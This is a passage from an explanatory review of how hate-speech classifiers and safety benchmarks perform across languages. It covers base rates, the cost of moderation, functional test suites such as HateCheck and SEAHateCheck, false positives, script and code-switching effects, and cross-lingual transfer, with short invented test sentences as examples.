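The narrower definition lowered the average base rate for the eight languages to 0.29%. In German, the share of hateful tweets fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. That drop alone would reduce precision from 31% to 10% for a classifier with the recall and false positive rate of the first language in the worked example.

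### The cost of human review

If so many flags are wrong, a platform can have people check them before it removes anything. Tonneau and colleagues calculate the share of all posts that moderators would have to read as:

share reviewed = recall × base rate / precision

In the first language of the worked example, this is 0.90 × 0.005 / 0.184, or 2.4% of posts, which matches the 24,400 flags.

Real classifiers did much worse. To catch more than 80% of the hate in HateDay, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which in English would be 5.1 million tweets a day. At the average base rate, only about one in eighteen of the tweets they read would be hateful. Reading 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate in most samples. In Turkish, even reading 10% would catch only 40%.

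Moderators can prevent more harm with the same effort if they read the most popular suspicious tweets first. In the later study, about two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of the early engagement. The researchers estimated that finding 80% of hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue, whereas preventing 80% of the engagement with hate would cost 7.9%. Both estimates assume that three people read every tweet, at 100 tweets an hour each, and that they act before many users see it. Using one reader per tweet would lower the cost of preventing that engagement to 2.6% of revenue, but one person would then decide whether each tweet stays up.

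## Test suites: what they measure and what they leave out

Classifiers score much higher on HateCheck than on HateDay partly because the base rates differ, but the two tests also contain very different sentences. The people who build a test choose which kinds of text to include, and that choice determines which mistakes the test can reveal.

### Why held-out data flatters a classifier

Researchers usually collect and label one set of posts, train the classifier on 80% or 90% of it, and test it on the rest, called the held-out sample. The held-out posts resemble the training posts in nearly every way, because researchers found them with the same search terms, the same annotators labelled them, and sometimes the same people wrote them.

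Suppose researchers collect posts by searching for insults, and nearly every post they find that contains both "immigrants" and "lazy" is hateful. A classifier trained on these posts can learn to flag that pair of words regardless of the rest of the sentence. The shortcut works on most of the held-out posts because they came from the same search. It fails on "It's unfair to call immigrants lazy", but if only 10 of 1,000 held-out posts are like this, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

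*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different set of tweets. On held-out tweets, they had macro-F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70. On the HateCheck suite of test sentences, which the researchers wrote, their accuracy was 63% and 60%, which works out to a macro-F1 of about 0.56 for both. Flagging every sentence would have given an accuracy of 69%, because 69% of the suite is hateful. HateCheck is deliberately difficult, so the drop doesn't mean that the held-out scores overstated performance on Twitter by the same amount.

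### Building a functional test

Functional testing comes from software engineering, where a tester gives a program inputs with known correct outputs and checks one ability at a time. To build such a test for hate speech, the author starts with a hateful template, such as "[GROUP] are lazy". Filling the gap with seven group names produces seven sentences that differ only in their target. The author then writes non-hateful twins, changing as little as possible. These invented examples follow HateCheck's pattern:

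| Sentence | Correct label | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are lazy. | Hateful | A plain insult |
| Immigrants are not lazy. | Not hateful | Negation |
| Saying "immigrants are lazy" is hurtful. | Not hateful | Counter-speech that quotes hate |
| You should stop calling immigrants lazy. | Not hateful | Counter-speech that refers to hate |
| Immigrants run the bakery. | Not hateful | A neutral mention of a group |
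| Cats are lazy. | Not hateful | A target that isn't a protected group |

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates the last contrast with "I hate women" and "I hate pizza".

Next, several annotators label every sentence, and the author discards any whose intended label the annotators don't confirm. Finally, the author runs the classifier and calculates its accuracy on each kind of sentence separately. A classifier that flags any sentence containing both a group name and "lazy" would misclassify only the negation and both kinds of counter-speech, which would make its shortcut easy to spot.

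The results for hateful sentences and their non-hateful counterparts have to be read together. SiftNinja, a commercial system that Röttger and colleagues tested, correctly classified 96% of sentences that negate hate, but only because it flagged so few sentences, including just 9% of the hateful ones.

Templates also make a test look larger than it is. HateCheck's 133 sentences of negated hate come from only about 19 templates, each repeated for seven target groups. A classifier that misreads one sentence will often misread the other six from the same template.

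### From HateCheck to Singapore

Röttger and colleagues decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities and kept 29, partly by dropping those, such as humour, where people disagree about the right answer. The finished suite has 3,728 English sentences.

Perspective API performed best of the four systems tested. It correctly classified 90% of the hateful sentences but only 48% of the non-hateful ones, and it wrongly flagged 96% of negated hate and 84% of counter-speech that quoted hate. One of the BERT classifiers correctly classified 35% of the template sentences that named women and 69–74% of those that named each of the other six groups. Since the sentences were otherwise the same, the group name must have caused the difference. A held-out sample would be unlikely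 to show this as clearly, because people attack different groups in different words.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages and 36,582 sentences. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose target groups that suited each language, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. The researchers tested one multilingual encoder, XLM-T, after fine-tuning it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its macro-F1 in Spanish was 0.85 on held-out posts and 0.70 on the suite. Its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin.

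*SGHateCheck* (2024) then adapted the method to Singapore, with sentences in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the local English-based creole.

### SEAHateCheck

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built *SEAHateCheck*, a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They began with 655 English templates from the earlier suites, covering 22 functional tests. For Indonesian, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 27 human-translated templates, used it to translate all 655, and had two native speakers edit the results line by line. For the other languages, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested translations, and two translators per language picked one, edited it or wrote their own.

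The translators for these three languages first translated one template per functional test and checked with local experts that each made sense in the country concerned. The models then received these translations as examples for translating the next 100 templates, which in turn served as examples for the rest.

Local experts chose which groups to name, using national laws as a guide. All four countries' lists include religion, ethnicity, and gender or sexual orientation. The lists for the Philippines and Vietnam add people living with HIV, and Thailand's adds vulnerable workers.

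Some problems remained after translation. Annotators found some of the Thai slurs too mild to make a sentence hateful. A Vietnamese template about refusing to date members of a group made no sense when the group was children. In Indonesian, the word *dan* ("and") sounded too formal to annotators from Jakarta but not to those from Surabaya.

Three native speakers of each language labelled a total of 16,415 sentences. Ng and colleagues kept a sentence only if all three gave it the intended label and nobody called it unnatural or unclear without context. This left 13,579 sentences, or 83%. Krippendorff's alpha for the hateful/non-hateful labels was 0.90 in Indonesian, 0.87 in Vietnamese, 0.80 in Thai and 0.77 in Tagalog, far above the 0.35 to 0.55 common for real hate speech. The labels are therefore reliable, but the suite contains hardly any borderline sentences.

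Ng and colleagues gave twelve models a definition of hate speech and a list of protected groups, and asked whether each sentence was hateful. None of the models is newer than January 2025. The table shows their F1 scores before any fine-tuning:

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
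| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B (based on Gemma 2) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Pangea 7B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
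| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

These appear to be macro-F1 scores. SeaLLMs flagged nearly every hateful Tagalog sentence, which would give it an F1 above 0.8 for the hateful class alone, but its score is 0.57. A model that flagged every sentence would have a macro-F1 of about 0.4.

Eight of the models performed worst in Tagalog, and the four best models performed worst in Thai. Ten of the twelve performed best in Vietnamese, although the paper's introduction singles it out as a weak point. The four sets of sentences come from the same templates, so these scores are easier to compare across languages than scores from unrelated datasets, though differences in translation quality could still affect them.

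Template sentences can sound stiff, so Ng and colleagues also had a regional language model, SEA-LION v2.1, write 19,802 sentences in a more colloquial style. On these, o3-mini's scores were 0.03 to 0.08 lower. Annotators checked 100 of the sentences per language, and their labels matched the intended ones only 80% of the time in Tagalog and 91% in Vietnamese, with the other two languages in between. Some of the models' apparent errors on this set are therefore probably due to wrong labels.

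### Negation and counter-speech

The overall scores hide a very uneven pattern. The next table shows the percentage of sentences that four of the models classified correctly in Tagalog and Thai:

| Model and language | Dehumanising insults | Negated hate | Counter-speech quoting hate | Counter-speech referring to hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Tagalog | 98 | 87 | 14 | 29 |
| o3-mini, Thai | 91 | 99 | 32 | 57 |
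| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Tagalog | 94 | 85 | 19 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Thai | 92 | 79 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Tagalog | 98 | 63 | 39 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Thai | 95 | 69 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek chat, Tagalog | 79 | 99 | 55 | 86 |
| DeepSeek chat, Thai | 72 | 99 | 52 | 71 |

The best model, o3-mini, struggled mainly with counter-speech, although Ng and colleagues describe both negation and counter-speech as unsolved. In Tagalog, it classified most negated hate correctly but wrongly flagged 86% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Weaker models failed at both, and SeaLLMs got 12% of negated hate and 1% of quoted hate right in Tagalog. DeepSeek seems to handle counter-speech best, but it also flagged less overall and caught only 38% of implied insults in Tagalog.

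Ng and colleagues think that models react to hateful words without accounting for how the sentence uses them. This fits the difference between the two tests, because a quotation leaves the insult intact, while a negation changes the insulting clause. The instructions may also have contributed. They defined hate speech as abuse of a protected group but didn't explain how to treat a text that quotes such abuse, so they could reasonably be read as covering hateful content anywhere in the text. Adding a sentence about quotations to the instructions would be an easy way to test this.

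The percentages are less precise than the number of test sentences suggests. Annotators checked 222 Tagalog sentences that quoted hate, but these came from only ten templates. A few unusual templates can't explain a failure rate as high as 86%, but a gap of a few points between models is little evidence that one is better.

### Mixed results from fine-tuning

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned the nine open models on labelled social media posts, with up to 5,000 per language, and tested them again:

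| Language | Models that improved | Average change in F1 | Hateful share of the training posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 8 of 9 | +0.08 | 50% |
| Vietnamese | 9 of 9 | +0.06 | 50% |
| Thai | 7 of 9 | +0.03 | 42% |
| Indonesian | 3 of 9 | −0.02 | 29% |

The Llama-based SEA-LION gained the most, rising from 0.58 to 0.74 in Tagalog. Ministral lost the most in these languages, falling from 0.67 to 0.56 in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues partly blame the shortage of hateful posts in the Indonesian training data, and the table seems to support this. But the Mandarin training data were balanced, and seven of the nine models still got worse on the Mandarin sentences from SGHateCheck. Ng and colleagues suggest that these sentences contain disguised spellings that were rare in the training posts. Evidently, a model can get worse when its training posts differ from the test sentences, even if the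 labels are balanced.

Fine-tuning generally raised precision. Scores on counter-speech rose in several languages but often stayed below 50%. In Indonesian, the models got worse at detecting implied insults and hate that mentions the group in one clause and attacks it in the next. Ng and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to training posts that contained plenty of open hate but few examples of counter-speech or indirect abuse.

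### A review of 37 benchmarks

Most safety tests in languages other than English don't use matched sentences like these. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety, and the other ten test general language ability, for comparison. Some of the safety benchmarks test detectors, while others test whether a chatbot will produce harmful text, so not all of the findings apply directly to speech detection.

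Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average for the 27 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | Full results for each language, with analysis | 1.44 |
| Scarce data | A method for coping with a lack of text | 1.33 |
| Native data | Text that mostly originates in the language | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | Design for the local culture from the start | 0.96 |
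| False positives | A measured error rate on harmless text | 0.93 |
| Local harm categories | Categories developed locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Community involvement throughout | 0.78 |
| Operational applicability | Use in a live system | 0.78 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic testing of both | 0.44 |

RabakBench, made for Singapore, and RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, had the highest totals, with 14 out of 18 each. SALAD-Bench, which is English-only, had the lowest, with 3.

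Only eight of the 37 benchmarks are fully native-authored. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are fully synthetic, and the other 25 mix methods. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ones, so a lack of people able to write in these languages doesn't fully explain the shortage of safety tests.

Translation can change the content that a safety test needs to preserve. SafetyBench initially used ChatGPT to translate its questions, but switched to another service because ChatGPT refused some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. LinguaSafe cut its translation error rate in Bengali from 71% to 12% by having language models rework the translations and people refine them.

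Even a perfect translation of an English test suite covers only the harms that its writers thought of. IndoSafety adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including misrepresenting Pancasila, the state philosophy. In its tests, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. SEAHateCheck only partly avoids this problem. Local experts chose its target groups and checked its wording, but its 22 functional tests are based on HateCheck's list, which drew on interviews with people at British, German and American organisations. The list has no separate test for insults built on a Thai proverb, for example.

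Native authorship can still represent countries unevenly. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark with prompts from eight countries, came from Egypt. Native authorship also takes substantial resources. AfriHate required more than 20 institutions, and RTP-LX paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its texts.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and likewise concluded that translated English benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. The two reviews discuss several of the same benchmarks, including LinguaSafe and PolyGuard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

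Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured false positives, while seven did not address them. Results from those five suggest this gap is serious. In RTP-LX, the small model Gemma 2B labeled up to 40% of harmless texts toxic. In CSRT, a benchmark of code-switched prompts, filters that block unusual-looking text stopped 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless code-switched ones. Those filters would have scored very well on a test with only harmful prompts.

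A benchmark with a low score here can still be useful for studying false positives. AfriHate scored 0 because it includes no analysis of false positives, but it contains neutral posts, so anyone who runs a classifier on it can calculate a false positive rate.

Separate reporting by language was the highest-scoring dimension, and the score understates how common the practice is, because all seven safety benchmarks that scored 0 cover only one language and had nothing to separate. Mustafa and Wu's more important criticism is that researchers often report results for each language without examining why they differ. On RabakBench, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 0.79 in Singlish and 0.02 in Tamil, so the average of 0.41 would be far from its performance in either language.

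Higher scores in one language can also mean that its test was easier. In one competition on hate speech detection, the best system for Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, had an F1 of 0.85, while the best for English had 0.81. The Bodo annotators also agreed with one another much more often, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.37 for English.

Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12. They gave the same score in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%, with a weighted kappa of 0.43. Agreement was good on local harm categories (0.71) but poor on native data (0.21), so the count of eight fully native-authored benchmarks is less certain than it looks. AraSafe, for instance, scored 1 for native data even though the review describes it as an example of native authorship. Mustafa and Wu resolved their disagreements and clarified the scoring rules but didn't measure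 agreement again. The broad pattern is believable, since a dimension that averages 0.44 is clearly neglected, but a one-point difference between two benchmarks means very little.

### Controlled sentences and natural text

Controlled sentences are good evidence of a particular weakness. If a model accepts "Immigrants run the bakery" but flags "Saying 'immigrants are lazy' is hurtful", the quotation probably caused the error. A good score doesn't establish that a classifier works well, because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it shows only that the classifier lacks the weakness being tested. They also published HateCheck's sentences online, so newer models may have seen them in training.

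HateCheck's labels follow one definition of hate speech, which a platform may not share. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. A platform that bans threats would want to remove it, so a model that flags it could be making the right decision even though HateCheck counts a false positive.

Most importantly, a test suite can't show how often a classifier will be wrong in use, because its authors decide how many sentences of each kind it contains. A classifier's overall false positive rate, f, depends on the mix of acceptable posts:

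f = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here s₁ is the share of acceptable posts that are of the first kind, such as counter-speech, and f₁ is the false positive rate on that kind. A functional test estimates f₁ but not s₁.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, and its classifier flags 86% of those that quote hate to condemn it, as o3-mini did in Tagalog. If 2,000 posts quote hate this way, the classifier wrongly flags 1,720 of them. If 20,000 do, it wrongly flags 17,200, nearly as many as all the false positives in the earlier worked example. The platform would have to sample real posts to learn which case is closer to the truth.

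The random samples in HateDay each contain only about 140 hateful tweets on average. That is enough to roughly estimate a model's overall performance, but too few to compare how well it handles negation, misspellings and implied insults, or to separate the effect of one word from the rest of a tweet. Random samples also include posts that annotators disagree about, which test suites filter out.

HateDay's false positives also included tweets that quoted hate, so the two methods agree on this point. But real counter-speech is often longer or more sarcastic than the templates, or depends on an earlier post, so a classifier's error rate on it could be higher or lower. To find out how often o3-mini flags real Tagalog counter-speech, researchers would have to collect such posts and have Filipino annotators label them, keeping those they disagree on.

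## Why error rates differ between languages

The four versions of SEAHateCheck share the same templates, yet every model scored higher in Vietnamese than in Tagalog. Languages differ in how much of their text models were trained on, how software splits their words, which scripts people write them in, and how much of their abuse depends on idiom. Most of these differences mainly cause models to miss hate speech, but some cause them to flag harmless text. A model trained on little text in a language can make either error.

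### Too little text to learn from

A language model learns a language from its pretraining data, the large general collection of text it is trained on before it is trained for a particular task. If that collection contains little Tigrinya, it includes few of the words that Tigrinya speakers use as insults, but people may still use the model to judge whether a Tigrinya comment is hateful.

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested ten models on comments from TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures. They used 1,000 comments per language, half of them hateful, and gave each model a definition of hate speech and six labelled examples. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

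| Comments in | GPT-4o: hate missed | GPT-4o: acceptable comments flagged | Mistral-7B: hate missed | Mistral-7B: acceptable comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 11% | 0.4% | 65% |
| English mixed with an Ethiopian language | 85% | 8% | 7% | 79% |
| Afaan Oromo | 92% | 6% | 10% | 91% |
| Amharic | 79% | 21% | 0% | 97% |
| Tigrinya | 68% | 37% | 4% | 96% |

In the three Ethiopian languages, a flag from GPT-4o or Mistral-7B is almost no evidence that a comment is hateful. In Afaan Oromo, GPT-4o flagged 8% of the hateful comments and 6% of the acceptable ones, while Mistral-7B flagged about 90% of both. None of the ten models was right more than 54% of the time in these languages, and guessing would give 50%. A shortage of training text weakens a model's ability to separate hate from other speech. Its default answer, usually "not hate" for GPT-4o and "hate" for Mistral-7B,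 then determines whether it mostly misses hateful comments or flags acceptable ones. These models are old, and newer ones may classify comments in the three languages more accurately.

Compressing a model, which stores its weights less precisely, may widen the gap in error rates between languages. A compressed version of LLaMA 3-70B found 489 of the 500 hateful comments in English but only one of the 500 in Tigrinya. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to compression, but they had no uncompressed version of the model to compare it with.

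Missed unsafe prompts seem to be more common than false positives. In *SingGuard*'s (2026) multilingual tests, several guard models flagged too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English, so their precision stayed high while their recall fell sharply. A company that tracks only false positives would not notice this. Sabadin and colleagues warn that the language a system handles worst can then look like the one it treats most fairly, and GPT-4o's false positive rate was indeed lower in Afaan Oromo than in English.

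They also compared five open systems with individual native speakers at telling hateful sentences from similar but harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between their best and worst languages was wider. The same may not be true of the strongest commercial models, since GPT-5.6 Terra did well on Arabic comments about women.

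A shortage of labelled data is a separate problem and easier to fix. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) measured LLaMA-3-8B in 14 languages before and after fine-tuning. With prompting alone, macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 100) ranged from 45 in Persian to 82 in English. After fine-tuning on labelled posts in each language, it ranged from 75 to 96. Persian gained 35 points and English 14. Some of the gain comes from learning one dataset's labelling conventions, but the prompted score evidently understated the model's ability in Persian. Training on too few hateful posts usually leads to missed hate speech, as it did for the Hindi, Arabic and French encoders.

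### Tokens, spelling and script

A language model splits text into tokens, and the set of tokens available to it reflects the material its makers collected. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a rarer script may be split into characters or even bytes. The Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) has three characters of three bytes each, so it could become as many as nine tokens. The model then has to work out the meaning from fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, which makes an insult easier to miss.

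Text that splits into more tokens also reaches length limits sooner. Singh and colleagues limited their BERT-type classifiers to 128 tokens, so the classifiers could not detect an insult beyond that point.

Inconsistent spelling also raises error rates. Many Urdu speakers type in Latin letters, and this Roman Urdu has no standard spelling. "Not", for example, can be *nahi*, *nahin*, *nai* or *nhi*. Each spelling produces different tokens, and the model sees each one less often. It therefore tends to miss slurs in unfamiliar spellings, and it can wrongly flag a harmless comment when it doesn't recognise the word for "not". One response is to collect more examples. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and Asif, 2026) fine-tunes models for Roman Urdu on more than 72,000 labelled comments.

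Urdu also has a script of its own, usually in the Nastaliq style of Perso-Arabic writing. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, asked five models to label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, to translate the posts into English, and to label their own translations:

| Model | Label changed | Normal in Urdu, hateful or offensive in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
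| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The last column shows the number of likely misses. Most of the changes were instead between "hateful" and "offensive", or from flagged in Urdu to normal in English.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute the missed posts to the script, but their check on translation quality makes this uncertain. They ran 125 posts through two independent translation systems and had three of the models label both translations. Labels for the two English versions of a post differed in 14–23% of cases, depending on the model. On the same posts, labels for the Urdu original and the model's own translation differed in only 10–14%. Changing the English wording can therefore change a label at least as often as switching from Urdu to English did, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the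 effect comes from the script.

The measure also leaves out posts that a model classifies as normal in both languages. All five models classified the original versions of 1,216 posts as normal, although the datasets' annotators had labelled them hateful. Nobody has yet checked whether the models or the annotators were wrong.

Labels changed least for Roman Urdu and for Roman Urdu mixed with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that these texts share more tokens with English because they use Latin letters. The evidence is limited because there was only one dataset for each, and the researchers converted the mixed dataset's emotion labels into harm labels.

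Script can cause false flags too. If most of the Bengali text in a guard model's training data consists of attacks, the model can learn to treat Bengali script as a sign of harm. Filters tested on the CSRT benchmark made a similar error, blocking most harmless Bengali queries. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) addresses the same problem with keywords by pairing harmful training prompts with harmless ones that use much the same vocabulary, so the shared words don't predict the label. Adding plenty of harmless text in every script should work the same way.

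### Code-switching

In the Ethiopian data, GPT-4o missed 14% of the hate speech in comments written only in English and 85% in comments that mixed English with Amharic, Afaan Oromo or Tigrinya. This is probably because the insult was often in the other language, which GPT-4o handles poorly, and the surrounding English looked harmless.

Perspective API had the same trouble with IndoHateMix, a set of posts from the Indian platform Koo. Singh and colleagues' figures imply that it missed about three-quarters of the hateful posts and flagged one or two percent of the others, even though a post counted as flagged if any of six scores exceeded 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, missed about half of the hateful posts and flagged about 8% of the others. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B missed about 27% and flagged about 11%. In the examples the researchers examined, Perspective missed hate that was indirect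 or mixed Hindi with English, and misclassified sarcastic posts.

Language mixing can't explain all of the difference in error rates. The annotators labelled some attacks on individual politicians as hateful, and a detector designed to detect attacks on protected groups might correctly not flag them. GPT-4o-mini also had the same macro-F1, 0.72, on IndoHateMix as on the English posts of HateXplain.

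These findings are compatible with the stable labels for mixed Urdu and English. Stability only means that a model gave the same answer for both versions, even if it missed an insult in both.

### Idiom, taboo words and translation

A model may miss an insult even when every word in the sentence is in its vocabulary. One Persian tweet in the data that Bokaei and colleagues examined blames the country's troubles on the beliefs of desert-dwelling "locust eaters", an insult for Arabs, and ends with an idiom about "the same soup and the same bowl", meaning that nothing changes. Half of the tweet is about food if read literally, and neither the model trained on Persian nor those trained on related languages detected the insult.

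Taboo words also vary between languages. Indonesian and Malay speakers both use "dog" and "devil" as slurs, so a model trained on Indonesian posts can learn to detect them in Malay ones. A model without such examples may interpret "dog" literally and miss the slur. Literal interpretation can also produce false flags, since "I'll eat your liver" is an expression of affection in Persian.

Detecting open abuse takes less local knowledge than detecting abuse that relies on cultural references. A model trained only on Persian posts recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult, and one trained on Spanish recognised crude insults against feminists in Chinese. But the Spanish-trained model missed a remark that the Yang family had ruined an emperor's reputation, which disparages women through a story from Chinese history. A model trained on Korean did better on remarks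 like this.

Many platforms could avoid the shortage of data by translating posts into English first. But translation can soften an insult, so that the model misses it, or render an idiom word for word, so that the model flags a harmless post. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite one study in which translating first improved results in three South Asian languages, and another that found translation ineffective for mixed-language text. Both results are plausible, because translation helps if the model's higher accuracy in English outweighs the loss of meaning.

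### Higher toxicity scores for German

Perspective API wrongly flagged far more text in German than in English, even though German has plenty of text and labelled data. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German originals typically scored 0.085 higher for toxicity than the translations. With a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in translation. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero.

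The translation software might have lowered the English scores by dropping German swear words. To check this, Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English and got similar results. Even summaries of German Wikipedia articles, which are rarely toxic, scored higher than English ones.

The researchers could not find the cause of the pattern in the German scores. It was the same in tweets with and without umlauts, and no particular words accounted for it. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of all the German results, which looks like a fault in the model rather than an effect of what the tweets said. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the model since.

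*From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into five languages, and Perspective gave 34 of them a higher score in Portuguese than in English. Average scores were also higher in German than in English. Flagging these sentences would be correct, but harmless posts in Portuguese and German may also get inflated scores.

### Training on one language and testing on another

Labelled data in one language can sometimes make up for a shortage in another. To find out when, Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. They trained on about 9,000 posts per language where they could, half of them hateful, but had only about 2,060 in Persian. They tested on posts in the original languages, whereas the earlier experiment with Korean, English and Arabic relied on machine translation.

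Within a language, macro-F1 ranged from 75 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English. Between languages, it varied far more:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Model trained on the tested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Arabic | Persian | 80 | 80 |
| Indonesian | Malay | 78 | 78 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Malay | Indonesian | 63 | 82 |
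| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Half of the Arabic test posts were hateful, so random guessing would score about 50 and giving every post the same label would score 33. The Chinese-trained model scored 38, which suggests that it flagged either nearly all of the Arabic posts or nearly none, but the study doesn't report which.

Bokaei and colleagues write that some models trained on another language beat the model trained on the language being tested. One of their examples is the Arabic-trained model on Persian, but those scores are tied when rounded to the nearest point. For Hindi, the paper gives the Hindi-trained model's score as 85 in one place and 80 in another, so the Urdu-trained model either tied it or beat it by five points. Either result is impressive because the Urdu posts were in Latin letters and the Hindi ones in Devanagari. Everyday Hindi and Urdu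 are very similar, and this seems to have mattered more than the difference in script.

They then tried three ways of combining languages. The table shows eight of the 14:

| Tested on | Own data only | All 14 languages | All 14, equal shares | Related cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
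| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Pooling the training data from all the languages made detection much worse in Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi. Bokaei and colleagues argue that pooling weakened the signals specific to languages with less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bengali had as many training posts as English, and giving every language an equal share of the data barely helped Persian or Malay. The pooled model also did 16 points worse than the Persian model on Persian, even though it had trained on all the same Persian posts. Conflicting labels may be part of the cause. The Persian dataset's definition of hate covers political beliefs, social class and appearance, which several of the other datasets leave out, so the pooled model had to learn contradictory rules.

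Training on clusters worked better. The researchers looked for groups of languages that transferred well to one another and found five:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

The paper reports an average gain of 5.6 points over training on a language's own data, but the gains it lists for individual languages average only 2.9. The lower figure is probably correct, and it is much closer to the gains of 2.4 and 2.1 points reported for two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B. All three models showed the same broad pattern, and pooling hurt performance in each.

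Because the researchers chose the clusters from the same matrix, some gain was to be expected. To check this, they removed one language from its cluster, trained on the rest and tested on the missing language. In the cluster with Persian and Arabic, all four scores were identical to those from the full cluster. If correct, this means a language's own posts added nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. For instance, a model trained on Persian alone scored 63 on Arabic, while one trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian scored 93. Someone should repeat this check before a platform relies on it.

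Similarity in grammar and ancestry had the strongest link with how well two languages transferred, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Overlap between the years of data collection came next at 0.35, and a difference in dataset size had a weak negative link (−0.19). These factors are not independent. For example, the English, French, Spanish and German datasets cover the same years and come from compilations by the same research group.

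Much of the variation remains unexplained, including the strong transfer from Indonesian to Persian, an unrelated language. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may help, since posts in some of these languages contain similar religious accusations and political complaints. They base this hypothesis on reading examples and did not measure cultural similarity.

### A joint evaluation of chatbots in ten languages

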